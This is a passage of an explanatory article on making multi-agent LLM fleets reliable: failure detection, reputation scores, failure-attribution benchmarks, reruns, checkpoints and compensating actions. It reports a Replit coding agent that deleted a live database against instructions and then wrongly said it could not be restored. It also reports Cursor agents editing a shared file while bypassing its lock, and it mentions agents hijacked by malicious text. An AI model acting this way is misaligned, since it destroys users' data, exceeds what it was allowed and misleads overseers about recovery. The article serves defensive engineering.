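| Claim checks, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Claim checks, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |

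The guardrail and the program that controlled handoffs often prevented infection only by stopping the team from finishing. Checking individual claims kept more of the useful content. The strictest setting used almost three times as many tokens as the fastest for a gain of five percentage points.

Detecting false claims helped little unless the program also blocked them. A version that checked claims but did not block or return any produced only 3.1% of results free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% for the undefended team, and used almost five times as many tokens.

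The defence program slowed the spread of the false claim. By the end of the runs, the claim had reached only 4% of agents in one team and 8% in another at the strictest setting, compared with 80% and 76% without the program. But the fitted value of βρ(A) was still above δ with the program running, so the claim could in theory have kept spreading, and a fleet that runs for weeks would give it much more time to do so.

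The program also depended on a reference that the researchers had built for their tasks, and it would have less to check claims against on questions where no trusted source exists. It also has to intercept the agents' messages, which is easiest when one organisation runs the whole team. Reid and colleagues warn that when agents from different organisations interact, some failures will be beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

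## Can a faulty agent be found, removed and its damage undone?

Checks at handoffs miss some errors, and the operator then has to find the node responsible, take it out of service and repair the damage. This is routine when a server crashes, because the server stops responding and a replacement can start from a saved copy of its data. It is much harder when an agent keeps running but produces wrong results.

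### Silent nodes and stalled locks

Most networks detect crashes with heartbeats, which are short messages that each node sends at regular intervals. If no heartbeat arrives from a node within a set time, called the timeout, the other nodes treat it as a suspected crash, though it may only be slow. Shortening the timeout speeds up recovery but causes more false alarms.

In 1996 Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg showed that even unreliable suspicions can be enough for consensus. They defined a failure detector as a component that gives each node a list of suspects. Consensus is possible if fewer than half of the nodes crash and the detector meets two conditions:

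1. Every crashed node eventually stays on every working node's list.
2. From some unknown moment on, at least one working node is on nobody's list.

Before that moment, the detector may be wrong about every node. No program can guarantee these conditions in a fully asynchronous network, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson. A program can meet them in a partially synchronous network. Suppose the timeout is three seconds and a heartbeat arrives after five. The observer takes the sender off its list of suspects and raises the timeout to six seconds. If delays have a limit, the timeout eventually exceeds it and the false alarms stop.

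Heartbeats can detect agents that crash. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a sixteen-agent project in which one agent accidentally killed its own control loop. But an agent's heartbeat would come from the software around the model, so it would continue while the model did nothing useful. Carlini found that the agents had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests instead of making progress. A timeout based on finished tasks would catch this, but it would also interrupt agents working on hard problems.

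The software company Cursor had a related problem when it ran hundreds of coding agents on one project. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents first claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock, which only one agent could hold at a time. Some agents held the lock too long, never released it or failed while holding it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Some agents also changed the file without taking the lock.

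The standard remedy for a node that dies while holding a lock is a lease, a lock that expires. But a lease can expire while a slow holder is still working, and then two nodes may write to the same file. To prevent this, the storage system can number the leases and reject writes that carry an old number. Cursor switched to a similar check: any agent could read the file, but a write failed if the file had changed since that agent last read it. Lin found this simpler and more robust. Agents had been able to ignore the lock, but a program enforced the new check.

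A timeout cannot detect an agent that promptly returns a wrong answer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that conventional programs often stop with an error message at the point of failure, whereas an agent can fail silently, and the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later.

### Trust that a node can spend

Sensor networks can detect some wrong readings by comparing neighbours. In 2004 Saurabh Ganeriwal and Mani Srivastava proposed that each node rate its neighbours' behaviour as good or bad and keep a reputation score for each of them. The score comes from the beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. After g good and b bad ratings, the estimated chance that the neighbour will behave well next time is

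(g + 1)/(g + b + 2)

A new neighbour starts with a score of 1/2. One with eight good ratings and two bad ones has a score of 9/12, or 0.75. The next rating raises this to 10/13 (about 0.77) if it is good, or lowers it to 9/13 (about 0.69) if it is bad. Nodes can also share their ratings, but ratings from nodes with low scores count for less.

A dishonest node can behave well until it is trusted and then start sending false readings. Suppose nodes ignore any neighbour with a score below 0.8. A node with 98 good ratings has a score of 0.99. After 23 false readings, its score is still 99/123, just above 0.80, so its neighbours don't ignore it until the 24th.

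Giving old ratings less weight shortens this period. If both counts are multiplied by 0.9 before each new rating, even a very long good record counts as only ten good ratings, and two false readings lower the score from 0.92 to 0.76. But the node also regains trust faster, since three correct readings bring its score back above 0.8. With or without this change, the score cannot stop a node that sends only correct readings until a false one would do serious damage.

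Reputation scores are harder to apply to agents than to sensors. Neighbouring thermometers should give similar readings, but agents in a fleet usually do different tasks, so there is less to compare. When most agents make the same mistake, comparing them lowers the score of the one that is right. A good record on easy tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will do on hard ones. And if a company updates the model, or an attacker uses malicious text to take over the agent, the old score no longer applies.

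### Who made the decisive mistake?

After a team of agents fails, its log may contain dozens of messages and several mistakes. Failure attribution means finding the decisive error, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, but at step 16 another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it. That was the decisive error, although the team did not give its wrong answer, five instead of six, until step 19.

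Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 agent systems. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours, about 27 minutes per run, labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then gave the same task to GPT-4o. It named the right agent most often, 53.5% of the time, when it received the whole log at once. It found the right step most often when it received the log one step at a time, but only 14.2% of the time. On logs of more than 90 steps, accuracy at finding the step was close to zero.

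Newer methods are much better. Many first work out which earlier steps each step used information from, then trace the error back. The table compares the original results with some of the best from 2026.

| Failed runs | Source of the result | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all 184 | Zhang, Yin and colleagues, best result in each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, all 184 | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
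| Who&When, 58 runs of a hand-built system | Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| LongRCA, 1,140 long runs | Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench* | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs with injected errors | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Errors are still hard to locate in long runs. In LongRCA, the decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the end, and more than a quarter of the runs continued for over 100 steps after it. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) got within five steps of the error in at most 36% of these runs. A stronger model doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Luo and colleagues tested six methods with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the hand-built system in Who&When, the best found the right step 36.2% of the time, even though the model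 also received the correct answer to each task.

When an agent makes a mistake, the steps it leads to often look worse than the mistake itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12. In the following steps it tried to recover and failed, and these steps looked more obviously faulty than the click. A method that scores each step separately tends to identify one of these later steps as the error.

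The high scores on Who&When Pro are partly due to how its runs were made. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators injected one error into a successful run and kept the result if the run then failed. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) tested one method on injected and natural failures of the same agent system, Magentic-One. The method found the faulty step in 80.9% of the runs with injected errors but only 31.0% of the natural failures. Part of the difference is because the natural runs were longer. Accuracy on injected errors also fell, to 56.1%, in runs with more than seven agent steps. The logs could also reveal which step had been injected. In 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, it was the only step that didn't match a separate record of the manager agent's instructions. Guo and colleagues removed this clue before their tests.

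An operator who relied on the best method to decide which agent to remove would remove the wrong one in more than a quarter of the Who&When failures. Even replacing the faulty agent with a fresh copy of the same model might not help, because the copy could make the same mistake.

Attribution is more useful for improving a system over many failures. Across all runs of the hand-built system, even the three simple methods of 2025 correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. Deng and colleagues used their method's diagnoses to revise agents' written instructions. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the same revision process without the diagnoses.

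### Rerunning a failure

A log records which events happened together, but not which of them caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who blames a failure on an earlier event should restore the agent to its state at that point, change only that event and rerun the agent.

The compiler project shows how well this can work. When Carlini's sixteen agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, with their new compiler, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so they made no more progress than one agent would have. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. A program compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled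 its share of the files correctly. If it failed, the program moved some of those files to GCC and tried again. If one file among 1,024 was miscompiled, halving the group each time would find it in ten tries. Different agents could then work on bugs in different files, although some pairs of files failed only in combination and needed a further search.

This method needs a trusted replacement for each part and a test that gives the same result every time, and agents often have neither. Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured how faithfully they could restore a saved state in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random. To isolate this problem, they replaced the language model with a fixed program. They restored each of 24 saved states several times, starting every copy with the same random seed, the number that determines a program's sequence of random choices. The copies always matched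 each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The saved states did not record how far the original run had advanced through its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved and restored this position, every copy matched the original. Comparing restored copies with each other would not have revealed the problem.

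An operator who uses a model over the internet may have no control over its randomness. Reruns can then show only how a correction changes the probability of failure. If a task fails in nine of ten ordinary reruns and in two of ten with one message corrected, the message probably mattered, but correcting it might not have saved the original run.

*CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service system that reruns failures where possible, changing the model, its instructions and its tools one at a time. If this doesn't isolate the cause, it records the cause as unknown or lists several. If it wrongly blamed the model, developers might train the model to work around a broken tool.

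### Checkpoints and replay

Once the operator knows when things went wrong, the simplest repair is to go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of a node's state. But restoring only the faulty node can leave the network in an impossible state. Suppose agent A saves a checkpoint at noon and sends agent B a wrong summary at 12:10. B saves its own checkpoint at 12:20. If A goes back to noon, B still has a summary that the restored A never sent. B must go back to a checkpoint from before 12:10, and any agent that has used B's later work must go back too. This is called the domino effect. Nodes can limit it by coordinating their checkpoints, so that every message recorded as received in one saved state is recorded as sent in the sender's.

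To avoid losing the work done since the last checkpoint, a node can log every message it receives. After a crash, it loads the checkpoint and processes the logged messages again in the same order. If the program is deterministic, this restores the state it was in before the crash.

Replaying an LLM agent's logged messages may not restore its earlier state, because the model can give a different answer to the same messages. For crash recovery, the operator can log the model's answers as well and reuse them, but this doesn't help undo a mistake. To do that, the operator has to remove the false message and have the model regenerate everything after it, as in the experiments by Yao and colleagues. The new run may avoid the old mistake and make another.

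### Payments, emails and deleted files

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which can always be cut back to an earlier point, from its effects on the outside world, which often can't be undone. For example, restoring an agent's context to its state at noon doesn't recall an email it sent at 12:10.

Replay can add to the damage by repeating such actions. It is safe if the actions are idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Setting a price to £10 is idempotent, but raising it by £1 is not. A payment can be made idempotent by giving each request a unique number, so that the bank ignores any repeat. This works when a program resends the same request, but a restarted agent might write a new request with a new number or a slightly different amount, and the bank would pay twice. *Always-On Agents* lists duplicated irreversible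 actions among the risks of restarting agents. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes one defence, which is to keep a separate record of irreversible actions and check it before a restored agent tries again.

Some actions can't be reversed but can be compensated for. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a long transaction made up of steps that each have a compensating action. If a travel agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. The customer may still have to pay a cancellation fee.

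Several recent systems apply this idea to LLM agents:

- SagaLLM (2025) generates the compensating actions when it plans a task and, if the task fails, runs them in reverse order, as *POLAR* (2026) explains.
- STRATUS repairs cloud services. It keeps a list of the actions it has taken, and a separate undo agent reverses them if a measure of the fault's severity shows that the repair made things worse. Its developers report that it fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents on two benchmarks.
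- *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that first retries an action if the error seems temporary, then asks the model for an alternative. If both fail, a program compensates the completed actions, starting with those that depend on others, and gives the model a report so that it can make a new plan.

STRATUS can check whether a repair worked by measuring the condition of the cloud service. There may be no comparable measure for a legal opinion or a research plan.

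A compensating action also has to exist. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. But *Can You Undo It?* points out that these labels don't specify how to reverse an action, who may do so, what it costs or how long it remains possible. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that services return this information with every call. If one call makes two bookings, one that can be cancelled within 24 hours and one within two, the agent would learn that it has two hours to undo both.

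When several agents act at the same time, even a correct compensation can do harm. Suppose one agent raises a price from £10 to £12, and another then raises it to £15 for a good reason. If the first change turns out to be wrong, restoring the price to £10 would also erase the second. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes this as an open problem. It recommends classifying actions before agents take them and requiring explicit permission for any that can't be compensated.

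*Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything. The agent then said the data could not be restored. Lemkin did not accept this and tried a rollback, which worked because the agent had not destroyed the copies it depended on.

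Repairs by agents can also cause new damage. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects that agents with permission to fix outages will fix many of them but eventually make one worse. Engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and a series of failed repairs, possibly while the agents kept making changes. This is a prediction, but it is a good reason to give operators a way to stop all the agents' repairs before starting their own.

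### Recovery without a diagnosis

In 1974 Edsger Dijkstra described self-stabilising systems, which recover without anyone finding the fault. Such a system reaches a correct state from any starting state, however corrupted, and then stays correct.

In one of Dijkstra's examples, machines in a ring take turns, for instance to use a shared file. With three machines, each stores a number from 0 to 2. Machine 1 has the turn if its number equals machine 3's, and it ends its turn by adding one to its number, or going back to 0 if the number is 2. Machine 2 or 3 has the turn if its number differs from the previous machine's, and it ends its turn by copying that number. The table starts with corrupted numbers that give two machines the turn at once.

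| Event | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Machines with the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fault corrupts the numbers | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 and 3 |
| Machine 2 copies machine 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine 3 copies machine 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Machine 1 adds one | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

From then on, exactly one machine has the turn. No machine had to detect the error or know what caused it.

The proof assumes that faults corrupt only the numbers and that every machine still follows the original rules. It also requires a precise definition of a correct state. An LLM agent meets neither condition by itself. Corrupted text in its memory can change how it behaves, and a random mistake can take it out of a correct state at any time.

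Operators of coding fleets get part of the benefit by putting the rules outside the agents. In Carlini's project, each session started in a fresh container, an isolated software environment, and the agent learned the state of the project from shared files and tests. A failing test gave some agent a reason to repair the code, whoever had broken it. Late in the project, agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes. Cursor's fleet also starts afresh after each cycle of work, and Lin writes that these restarts are still necessary to stop agents from drifting off course.

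Testing can restore a project only to a state that passes the tests. Carlini warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. The finished compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but it still couldn't build every program, and attempts to fix its remaining faults often broke something else.
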